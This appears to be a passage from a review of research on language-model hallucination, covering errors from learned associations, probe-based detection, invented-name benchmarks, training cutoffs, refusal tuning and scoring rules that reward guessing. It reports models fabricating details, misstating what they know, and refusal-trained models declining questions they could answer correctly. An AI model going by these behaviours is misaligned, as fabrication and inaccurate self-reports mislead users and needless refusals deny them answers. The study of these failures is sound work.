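For example, a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. Suppose it gives Chicago a probability of 0.9 with the name visible and 0.3 with the name blocked. If we treat all other cities as one option, the divergence is about 0.30. If the model guesses "Portland" for the unknown Brenda Johnston, and blocking her name lowers the probability only from 0.4 to 0.3, the divergence is about 0.01.

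Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They called wrong answers above it associated hallucinations, meaning that a strong learned link to the subject produced them, and wrong answers below it unassociated hallucinations, which draw on little or nothing the model learned about the subject. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated. Mistral's figures were similar.

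They then divided the people into three bands by the page views of their Wikipedia articles. The table shows Llama's answers about people in the lowest and highest bands.

| Share of all answers | Least viewed people | Most viewed people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

These are shares of all answers. Among wrong answers only, associated hallucinations made up about 1% for the least viewed people and 29% for the most viewed. Most of Llama's errors were therefore generic guesses, even for the most viewed people. But people probably ask about well-known subjects more often than obscure ones, so associated hallucinations may make up a larger share of the errors users see than of the errors in this test.

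### Ignorance is easier to detect than a misleading link

The two kinds of error look different inside the model. In Llama's middle layers, the state at a person's name was about as strong for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and about 5% weaker for unassociated ones. By layer 25 of 32, the states at the end of different sentences had an average similarity of about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and about 0.5 for unassociated ones, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. When little information about a person reaches the end of the sentence, the state there mostly reflects the wording of the template, which is the same for everyone.

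This likeness makes ignorance detectable. Cheang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell wrong answers from correct ones using Llama's internal states. They tested the two kinds of error separately, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers for training and 200 of each for testing. They also tried scores that can be computed without the internal states. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

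| What the detector uses | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| State at the last word of the sentence | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| State at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Page views of the person's Wikipedia article | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

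Every method did well when Llama had no relevant knowledge to draw on, and badly when the name had led it to a wrong answer. In the second case, the probability of the answer did not help, because a strong link to the name concentrates the model's probability on a few options, whether or not they are right. Repeated sampling did a little better, at 0.62, but it works when a model's guesses vary, and a model that links Obama with Chicago will tend to produce Chicago again.

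A detector that used only the page views of a person's Wikipedia article, with no access to the model or its answer, scored 0.87 on unassociated hallucinations. The best probe scored 0.06 higher. Most of the probe's success could therefore come from detecting that a person is obscure, which would make it a good signal of familiarity but a poor test of whether an answer is true.

A single figure for both kinds of error would hide this difference. If one probe scored 0.93 and 0.69 on the two kinds, and they occurred in the proportions that Llama produced, its overall AUROC would be about 0.89. As with the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a high score can come almost entirely from separating what the model has stored from what it hasn't. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds separately. They also found that training a probe on both kinds together lowered its AUROC on unassociated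 hallucinations from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

So a model's errors about Pell should be easier to flag than its errors about Brunel. If it has stored nothing about Pell, its state at the end of the sentence will resemble its state for thousands of other unfamiliar people. But if it names one of the many engineers Brunel worked with as his father, because it has linked the two men, its state will resemble its state when it answers correctly.

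### Teaching a model to decline

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to act on the difference. They trained one copy of Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, and another to decline 1,000 that had led to associated ones. They also trained both copies on 1,000 questions that Llama had answered correctly, paired with its original answers, to teach them when not to decline.

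| Share of questions declined | Trained on unassociated hallucinations | Trained on associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| New questions with unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 23.5% |
| New questions with associated hallucinations | 28% | 33% |

The first copy learned to decline questions about unfamiliar people, including ones it had not seen in training. The second, trained on the harder kind of error, declined only a third of the new questions of that kind. According to Cheang and colleagues, the internal states behind unassociated hallucinations share a geometric pattern that training can link to refusal, whereas those behind associated hallucinations differ from person to person and have no common pattern.

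The first copy also declined 29.5% of the questions that Llama had answered correctly, slightly more than the 28% it declined when Llama's answer was an associated hallucination. It had learned to decline when it had little information about a person, which didn't help it distinguish correct answers from those based on misleading associations.

If we apply these rates to the original 12,293 questions and assume that the copy's remaining answers stay the same, it would answer about 4,800 questions and get 51% of them right, compared with 29% when it answered everything. It would also lose about 1,000 correct answers. Associated hallucinations would rise from 16% of its errors to 43%, because the training mostly removes the other kind. Users would see fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them would involve people the model does have information about, where users have less reason to suspect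 an error.

### Wrong answers that are better known than the truth

If learned links cause some errors, wrong answers should tend to be entities that appeared often in the model's training data. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* with questions about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on it, and the strength of its link to the question's subject by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

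When ChatGPT was wrong, roughly 40% to 70% of its answers, depending on the topic, were better known than the right answer. Between 20% and 40% appeared with the subject of the question in more articles than the right answer did. For example, a model asked who directed a film might name a more famous director, or the film's producer, whose name often appears alongside the title.

The 40% at the lower end of the first range is weak evidence, because about half of a model's wrong answers would be better known than the truth even if it picked them at random from the right answers to other questions. Films go against the pattern, since the median wrong director had a page in 5 language editions and the median correct one in 21. The pattern was clearest for basketball players, where the median wrong city had a page in 186 editions and the median correct one in 75. Only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces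 for players were distinct, compared with about 80% of its wrong directors and performers. When a model hasn't learned where a player was born, it seems to answer with one of a few big cities.

A city named for that reason would often be an unassociated hallucination in Cheang and colleagues' sense, since it fits almost any player. A producer named in place of a director would more likely be an associated one. Ni's measures can't separate these two kinds of error because they describe the answers, not what the model relied on to produce them.

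Ni and colleagues also asked whether a model is more confident in wrong answers that are more strongly linked to the subject. They measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer, and used a rank correlation that controls for how well known the subject and the answer are. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, the correlation between confidence and the number of shared articles was 0.50 for films, 0.66 for songs and only 0.04 for basketball players, few of whom share more than an article or two with any city. For the open models, it was between 0.14 and 0.46 on films and songs, and it was no weaker in larger versions of one of them, Qwen2.5. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that all these results are correlations, and Wikipedia is only a stand-in for training text that they could not see.

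The number of articles that mention both the entity and the answer can still help to find errors, because right answers usually have more of them. When ChatGPT named the directors of films, its correct answers appeared with the film in a median of 9 articles, and its wrong ones in 2. When Ni and colleagues trained a small network on both the model's confidence and this count, the average AUROC across models and subjects rose from 0.84 to 0.88. Page views did not help detect associated hallucinations in the Llama test because they describe only the person. A count of shared articles describes the link between the person and the answer, which is closer to what a check needs to examine. A check based on this count would still accept "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, since many articles mention both.

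Counting Wikipedia articles uses outside evidence, so this isn't a closed-book check. Ni and colleagues also tried a closed-book version, in which the model estimated the counts itself. Using confidence alone, they correctly sorted an average of 77.1% of answers into right and wrong. Adding all the popularity measures from outside sources raised this to 83.7%, and adding the model's own estimates instead raised it to 79.0%. A model seems to have some information about how well known its answer is, but much less than an outside count provides.

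### How much of the contrast comes from the method

The labelling in the Llama and Mistral tests partly guarantees the result. Cheang and colleagues define associated hallucinations as errors that depend on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, so a detector that measures this dependence is bound to confuse them with correct answers. They concede that the strong flow of attention from the name in associated hallucinations follows from their labelling. As independent support, they cite two other tests, in which corrupting the states at the name and at the end of the sentence mattered as much for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. These tests are only partly independent, because whatever the model has assembled at the name can affect the answer only through attention.

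The dividing line is also somewhat arbitrary. It is an average, so some correct answers must fall below it, and these would have counted as unassociated under the same rule if they had been wrong. Errors that depend moderately on the name therefore count as unassociated, and a different line would change the proportion of one error in six.

The definition does not by itself explain why every other signal failed. If a model's states recorded whether an answer is true, separately from how much it relies on the subject, a probe trained on 1,000 examples of each kind could have detected this. The best probe reached 0.69, better than chance but poor, so the states may contain some of this information. A larger probe or more training examples might find more, and no such test can show that the information is absent.

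Nobody has yet shown that the same proportions hold for the strongest models. Cheang and colleagues used models with seven and eight billion weights, and Ferrando and colleagues used models with two to nine billion, because studying internal states requires access that companies rarely give. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models have stored far more of Wikipedia, so these models should make fewer errors from ignorance on subjects Wikipedia covers. If so, a larger share of their mistakes will involve names they recognise, which these detectors miss. Even a very large model may have nothing stored about parish surveyors, and the familiarity signal should still work there.

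The form of the test also matters. Cheang and colleagues used unfinished sentences with a single right ending, whereas someone checking Pell's biography has a page of free prose. The researchers took each model's most likely answer without letting it reason first. They also didn't ask the models to state their confidence in words, so their results don't show how well a direct true-or-false question would catch the two kinds of error.

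Familiarity also seems to affect true-or-false judgments. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, showed 21 open models a list of 100 statements, then asked whether an ordinary true statement was correct. Some lists drew on fiction that the models had probably seen in training, with statements such as that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, such as a city of Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. The lists of invented names generally led the models to reject more of the true statements they had previously accepted than the fiction lists did, often more than half. Unfamiliar names in the prompt can therefore change a model's judgment of facts it has stored, so a familiarity signal in this setting can cause errors as well as provide information.

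## Invented entities and events after the training cutoff

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it is often hard to tell whether the training text lacked the fact or the model stored it and failed to recall it. Questions about invented things or about events after the training text ends remove that doubt. The model can't have learned the answers, so these questions test only whether it detects that it lacks them.

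### Names that refer to nothing

To grade a model's answer about when Pell was born, someone has to look up the date. If Pell were an invented person, any birth year would be wrong, and the grader would only have to check whether the model gave one or declined to answer. The hard part is inventing names that sound real but refer to nothing.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) used a program to invent more than 60,000 names. To make technical terms, the program joined parts of real words and put the result into a real phrase. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" to turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To name events and creative works, it attached a rarer phrase to a common pattern, as in a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human. It then searched for each name in Dolma, a public collection of training text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens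 (words or pieces of words), and dropped any name it found.

A name with no matches in Dolma may still exist, because the search finds only exact wording and Dolma's text stops in 2023, as Jung and Gonen acknowledge. Some of the terms also have an obvious meaning, such as "levamisole dermatitis", since levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin. A model that explains the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug is guessing sensibly, but its answer counts as an error unless it hedges. The error rates for terms may therefore be a little too high.

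### Questions that take existence for granted

"What does X mean?" and "Where was X discovered?" presuppose that X exists, while "Is X a real term?" does not. Jung and Gonen asked 21 models both kinds of question and had another model judge whether each reply declined or described X as if it were real. Six open models with seven to twelve billion weights answered questions about every X in the set. On average, they gave false content in 16.2% of cases when asked whether X exists and 33.4% when asked what X means. Across all the basic questions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

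The table shows results for four models on smaller samples of about 1,000 terms and 1,200 names of events, works and places.

| Share of replies with false content | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
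| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, shows the effect of wording most clearly. It almost never said an invented term was real when asked directly, but it explained more than half of the terms when a question assumed they were real, even though it had enough information to decline. Asking directly is not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better with the direct question on invented names, and Llama 3.1 8B gave false content about terms more often when asked whether a term exists (14%) than when asked for a date (1%).

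Larger and more specialised models were not reliably better. Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice the rate of the 8B version. A version of Mistral trained on legal text gave false content about invented legal terms in 90% of cases, compared with 64% for the general version. But a medical version of Gemma did much better than its general counterpart on invented medical terms. Replies that declined could also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies, of which 23 made checkable claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false.

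### Recognition or general caution

A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score on invented names, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real things that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Many of the models declined to answer far more often for invented names than for real ones, which suggests that they can tell the difference to some extent. But the models that declined most often for invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to decline more often for real ones.

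In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off with 13 models. They created fake names by mixing up those of real species and medicines, and had language models make up businesses, products and events. The share of invented things that a model described as real ranged from 6.9% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86.4% for Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 8B described only 13% as real, but it declined to answer 83% of questions drawn from Wikipedia, which its training text probably included. GPT-4o declined to answer only 4% of the Wikipedia questions but described 42% of the invented things as real.

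Jung and Gonen argue that invented names can stand in for rare real ones, which are harder to test because someone has to establish the right answers first. For the rare names, they used real things that appear at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question and kind of name, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented names correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare names and 0.322 with the rate for common ones. A model that describes made-up conferences will therefore probably make things up about obscure real ones too.

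The correlation is based on how often models decline and doesn't show whether they were right to. A model that has stored a line about Pell from a county history should answer some questions about him, and a test on invented names can't show whether it will. A general tendency to decline also raises both figures.

### Checking the thing before the detail

Suppose the model adds to Pell's biography that he published *The Moorland Surveyor's Companion* in 1846, but no such book exists. Using Chain-of-Verification, the model might generate the question "When did Pell publish *The Moorland Surveyor's Companion*?" This question assumes that the book exists and prompts the model to give a year. If the model answers 1846 again, the check will wrongly confirm the claim.

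A self-check should test whether an entity or event exists, and whether the model has any information about it, before testing whether a detail is right. If the model has no information about a book, there is no point in asking it to check the publication year. The internal features that respond to unknown names might help with this first step, since they don't depend on how a question is worded.

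The existence question also has to allow "I don't know" as an answer, because a model with no stored information about Pell may wrongly answer that there was no such person.

These tests also don't show how well a model would recognise its own inventions. Bang and colleagues noticed that models often recognised that names they had made up didn't exist, so the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them. The models' ability to recognise their own made-up names is encouraging, but they had been told to invent them. A book title that a model makes up unprompted while writing a biography may be harder for it to reject.

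### Three kinds of recent fact

Events after the training cutoff can leave a model in three different positions.

- **A new entity.** A company founded last month is unknown to the model, just as an invented company would be. The difference is that it exists, so a check that reports "no such company" is mistaken.
- **A new fact about a known entity.** A model trained before September 2025 will recognise the tennis players Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula, but it can't have learned who won their US Open semi-final that month. It has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. As with Brunel's hatter, a check based on how familiar the names are would find nothing wrong.
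- **A changed fact.** The model learned an answer that was true when someone wrote it down and is now false.

Bang and colleagues do not count the last kind of error as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training text. Their example is a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris hosted them in 2024. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but the distinction is useful to a developer because teaching a model to decline when it has no information won't fix an outdated answer.

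### Why a self-check confirms an outdated answer

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2 7B who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. The model's training text ends in September 2022, and it named Tom Wolf, who was governor at that time. Josh Shapiro had since replaced him.

The usual self-checks probably won't catch this error, because many documents in the training text call Wolf the governor. Asking directly, sampling twenty new answers and using a separate verification prompt will probably all produce Wolf again. If a user suggests Shapiro, the correct answer, the training text gives the model good reason to reject it.

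A model could do better here by reasoning about dates. Pennsylvania's governors can serve only two terms in a row, and Wolf's second ended in January 2023. From this and today's date, a model can infer that Wolf must have left office, but not who replaced him. For the many posts with no fixed term, it can at most infer that a change is likely.

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether existing methods can detect changed facts, using six small open models and questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. Methods based on uncertainty, including semantic entropy, and methods that look for signs of truth in the models' internal states had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57. These low scores are not surprising, because the methods were designed to detect doubt or error rather than change, but they mean that an outdated answer can look well supported.

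A probe trained on examples of changed and unchanged facts reached 0.83 to 0.95. Elbadry and colleagues restricted the test to questions about years after each model's cutoff, because otherwise the probe could do well partly by using the year in the question. They also gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. The probe's score was nearly always higher for the model with the earlier cutoff.

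This shows that the score depends on the model and not only on the question. But the probe can't have detected the change, since neither the weights nor the prompt contained information about it. It may instead estimate how likely a change is, for example from how often football clubs replace coaches. If so, the score could help identify answers that might be out of date, but it couldn't distinguish a coach who has left from one who has unexpectedly stayed.

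Further training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a made-up fact in a model's training text with a new version, the model soon gave the new answer to questions. But when asked to verify each version, it accepted both. They expect the same with real facts, because texts that report a new fact rarely say that the old one no longer holds.

Users may also not realise that the answer to a question depends on the date. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, but the model cited older, less protective American limits and did not warn that they might be out of date.

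### Judging claims made after the cutoff

Models get worse at answering questions about events after their cutoff. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of notable world events, accuracy fell for events from 2023 to 2025, and most models more often declined to answer. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found the opposite when models judged claims. They collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had examined between 2007 and 2024, and asked five models to label each one true, false or "no verdict".

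| Model | Accuracy on claims before its cutoff | Accuracy on claims after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 68.6% |

Llama 3.1 70B stayed at about 55%, and nobody outside the company that makes Mixtral, the fifth model, knows its cutoff.

These figures don't show that models can verify news that wasn't in their training data. Saju and colleagues point out that a claim published after the cutoff may be about an earlier event. They also suggest that models judge claims partly by style, such as how formal or detailed the wording is. The wording of an invented rumour may give it away even if the model has no information about its subject. Developers may also have updated the commercial models with later text.

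The improvement after the cutoff may have other explanations. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so its overall accuracy of 73% must cover only the claims it judged. If a model declines the harder recent claims, its accuracy on the rest will rise. The claims up to 2020 also came from an older collection than the later ones, so the comparison partly reflects a change of source. GPT-3.5's odds of a correct verdict rose by about 10% for each year later that a claim appeared, so the improvement may continue a trend in the claims themselves. A test that paired true and false versions of the same recent event would rule out most of these explanations.

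### Whether models know where their knowledge ends

A model could handle questions about recent events sensibly if it could correctly state its training cutoff and declined to answer about anything later. Pęzik and colleagues tested whether models do both, using 1,713 questions about news stories from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and used a statistical method to find the dates at which its scores dropped sharply. They also asked the models for their cutoffs.

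| Model | Cutoff stated by the model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Scores drop | Declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Apr 2024 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Sep 2021 | Jul 2024 | Sep 2023 | 32% |

Stating a training cutoff and declining questions about later events seem to be separate abilities. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a cutoff several months too early but declined nearly every question about events after its real one. GPT-OSS 120B gave a date about two years too early and still tried to answer most questions about events it couldn't have learned about. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the lowest rate of declining after the drop, at 13%.

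The two dates for Claude Sonnet 4 also show that knowledge can fade in stages. The model declined 29% of questions about events before February 2023, 47% of those about the next 22 months, and 95% of those about later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that different phases of training may have used text from different periods. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can also extend up to a few months past the cutoff date its developer gives.

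Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured where models' knowledge ends and where their claims to knowledge end, using the same 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, including share prices, inflation rates and interest-rate decisions. Each model chose among a few possible values for each fact. In a separate question, it chose a value together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". The paper measured accuracy on facts that a model couldn't get right by repeating last month's figure, and guessing would score about 27%.

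GPT-5's accuracy and its claims to know both ended with facts from the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. It said it did not know any of the 231 later facts in the accuracy test. But it also said it did not know 46% of the earlier ones, and when asked to choose those values from four options, it was right 75% of the time. Some of these denials may be fair, since picking the right price from four is easier than recalling it. Still, a user who took "I do not know" to mean that the model had stored nothing would often be wrong.

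Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know values until early 2023, seven quarters later. In the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, the same model's scores held up until February 2023 and didn't reach their lowest level until September. This is probably because newspapers and websites repeat major news far more often than the closing price of one share in one month. A model that relies on a single cutoff date will therefore claim to know many rarer facts from the months before it that it never learned.

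## Training models to admit ignorance

Gemma had features that respond to unknown names before chat training, and chat training seems to have linked them to the words "I don't know". Developers can also build this link deliberately through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples pair questions about many unfamiliar people with refusals, the model can learn to refuse questions about Pell too, even though he isn't among them.

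### Refusal tuning, step by step

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because it makes the model complete every answer, even when it never stored the fact. Their alternative has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in the training set.
2. Compare its answers with the correct ones. Questions it got right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
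3. Write an example for each question, containing the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model is sure, and the ending "I am sure" or "I am unsure".
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

Suppose a model being trained with R-Tuning correctly gives Brunel's birth year as 1806 but gives Pell's as 1811. Brunel's training example contains 1806 and ends with "I am sure", while Pell's contains the correct year, 1814, and ends with "I am unsure". After training, the model answers a new question and then completes the words "I am", so a program can withhold any answer the model marks as unsure. In a variant, "I don't know" replaces the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses this variant and describes R-Tuning as widely adopted.

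Zhang and colleagues trained models with 3 to 13 billion weights to admit ignorance, and held back half of the topics for testing. They measured average precision, which is 100 when every right answer gets more confidence than every wrong one. On held-back topics in a set of factual questions, the largest model scored 77.3 after this training and 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. But ordinary fine-tuning did better in two of the six comparisons on held-back topics. The models trained to admit ignorance also refused 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as those about made-up concepts, while the other models refused at most 35%. These sets contain no answerable questions, so they don't show whether the models refuse too readily.

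The method can also sort questions without using correct answers. In one version, the researchers asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. This did better than sorting by correctness in 8 of 12 comparisons.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that prompting alone doesn't produce good calibration, but that training on about a thousand graded answers is enough to beat the methods they compared it with. They also found that the training has to change the model's internal states, not only add a classifier on top of them.

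### Labels that fit the model

If one model's training text included the county history that mentions Pell and another's did not, "I don't know" may be the right label only for the second model. A developer who used the same labels for both might teach the first to refuse a question about a fact it had stored, or the second to produce a date it had never learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way it was trained to answer other unfamiliar questions, so a model trained to answer them with precise dates will give precise dates.

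Labels made for one model partly suit another, because some questions are hard for every model. Kapoor and colleagues found that many models can estimate the uncertainty of other models' answers as well as their own. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 questions that smaller models had already answered. In 13 of 15 comparisons, its answers varied more on the questions the smaller models had got wrong than on those they had got right. Labels made for another model would therefore be wrong mostly on facts that only some models have stored.

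Asking a question once is not enough to determine whether a model has stored the answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

| Category | Most likely answers | Random samples | Share of questions |
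|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with every prompt | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | At least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

A test that checks only the model's most likely answer would group the weakly known facts with the unknown ones, so at least 53% of the questions would get a refusal label. But taking 160 samples also allows for lucky guesses. If a model has stored nothing about Pell and guesses evenly among 20 plausible birth years, at least one sample will almost certainly be the correct year, 1814, and the fact will count as weakly known.

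The "unknown" label was more reliable, since the model got at most 3.2% of the questions with that label right after fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues also tried labelling facts as unknown when the model gave the correct answer a low P(True). The model later got many more of those questions right, so in this test a true-or-false self-check was worse than repeated sampling at identifying facts the model didn't know.

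### New facts can damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues designed these categories to test whether fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it hallucinate more. They kept the number of training examples fixed, varied the share of unknown facts, and tested the model on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it got more of the other questions wrong.

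The clearest case is a version trained only on unknown facts. It answered 95.6% of the test questions on highly known facts correctly when training stopped at the best point, but only 55.8% when training continued until it could reproduce every example. A version trained equally long on highly known facts answered 98.4% correctly.

Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted accuracy on the test questions, in percent, quite well:

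accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the fraction of the training set that consists of known examples the model has learned, and *u* is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Accuracy for that mixture fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, also 4.2 points, between the best stopping point and the end of training.

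The harm also spread to other kinds of questions, so learning where a place is could increase errors about who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to answer even when it has no stored facts to draw on. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites another explanation, that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the damage. The experiment used only one model, so the size of the effect may differ in others.

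They then replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". The table shows results at the best stopping point, as shares of all test questions.

| Training examples for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Refusal training removed more than half of the model's wrong answers, but also about one in six of its right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

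### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is one reason hallucinations persist after later training. Guessing Pell's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores 0. Suppose two models have each stored the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 more right and 36 wrong, and scores 64, so a developer who wants to lead a ranking will prefer it.

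Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10 and may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers therefore think that the main tests need new scoring and that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

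Their proposal is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score is

*c* − (1 − *c*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for this case, which must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 breaks even at a confidence of 0.67.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6, one with a 75% chance scores 0, and one with a 60% chance scores −0.6. A guess at Pell's birthday scores about −2.99. The model that abstained on 40 questions still has 60 points, and the guesser has 64 − 108, or −44.

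By the same rule, the version of PaLM 2-S trained to refuse does better than the other version whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.19 points. With a penalty of 3 points, it scores −31 per 100 questions, compared with −128. Its score is still negative because it was right on only 62% of the questions it answered. That is below the 75% target, so it should have refused more.

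### Incentives are not the whole explanation

Kalai and colleagues argue that improving accuracy won't eliminate hallucinations, because some questions can't be answered and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts their argument about scoring and adds that training has the same effect when its rewards favour long, confident answers over accurate ones.

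Other explanations concern the model itself. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the cause in an internal mechanism that chooses between answering and abstaining. Results from PaLM 2-S suggest that fine-tuning on new facts can add errors regardless of what the test rewards. These explanations are compatible with the scoring explanation, because a developer's choice of tests affects which mechanisms later training strengthens.

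Better scoring also can't supply a confidence estimate that the model lacks. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 as Barack Obama's birthplace. With a confidence target of 0.75, answering looks best, but the model loses 3 points because the answer is wrong.

He, He and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each prompt and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. They put a target between 0 and 0.9 in each prompt and rewarded answers by the rule above. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed because the model refused equally often at every target.

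He and colleagues traced the failure to a common step that takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for its group of responses, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. With a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the step leaves them unchanged. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, but the step turns them into 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The researchers left out the division and scaled down the rewards for high targets, gradually increasing the scaling to keep training stable.

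The new method worked on average over eight tests. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that a model with four billion weights refused rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. Results for a larger model, Qwen3 30B, depended heavily on the kind of question.

| Test | Right when forced to answer | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, trained on targets | Score, ordinary training | Score, trained on targets |
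|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.6% | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% | 0.265 | 0.209 | −0.198 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 8.3% | 0.372 | 0.368 | −0.309 | −0.132 |

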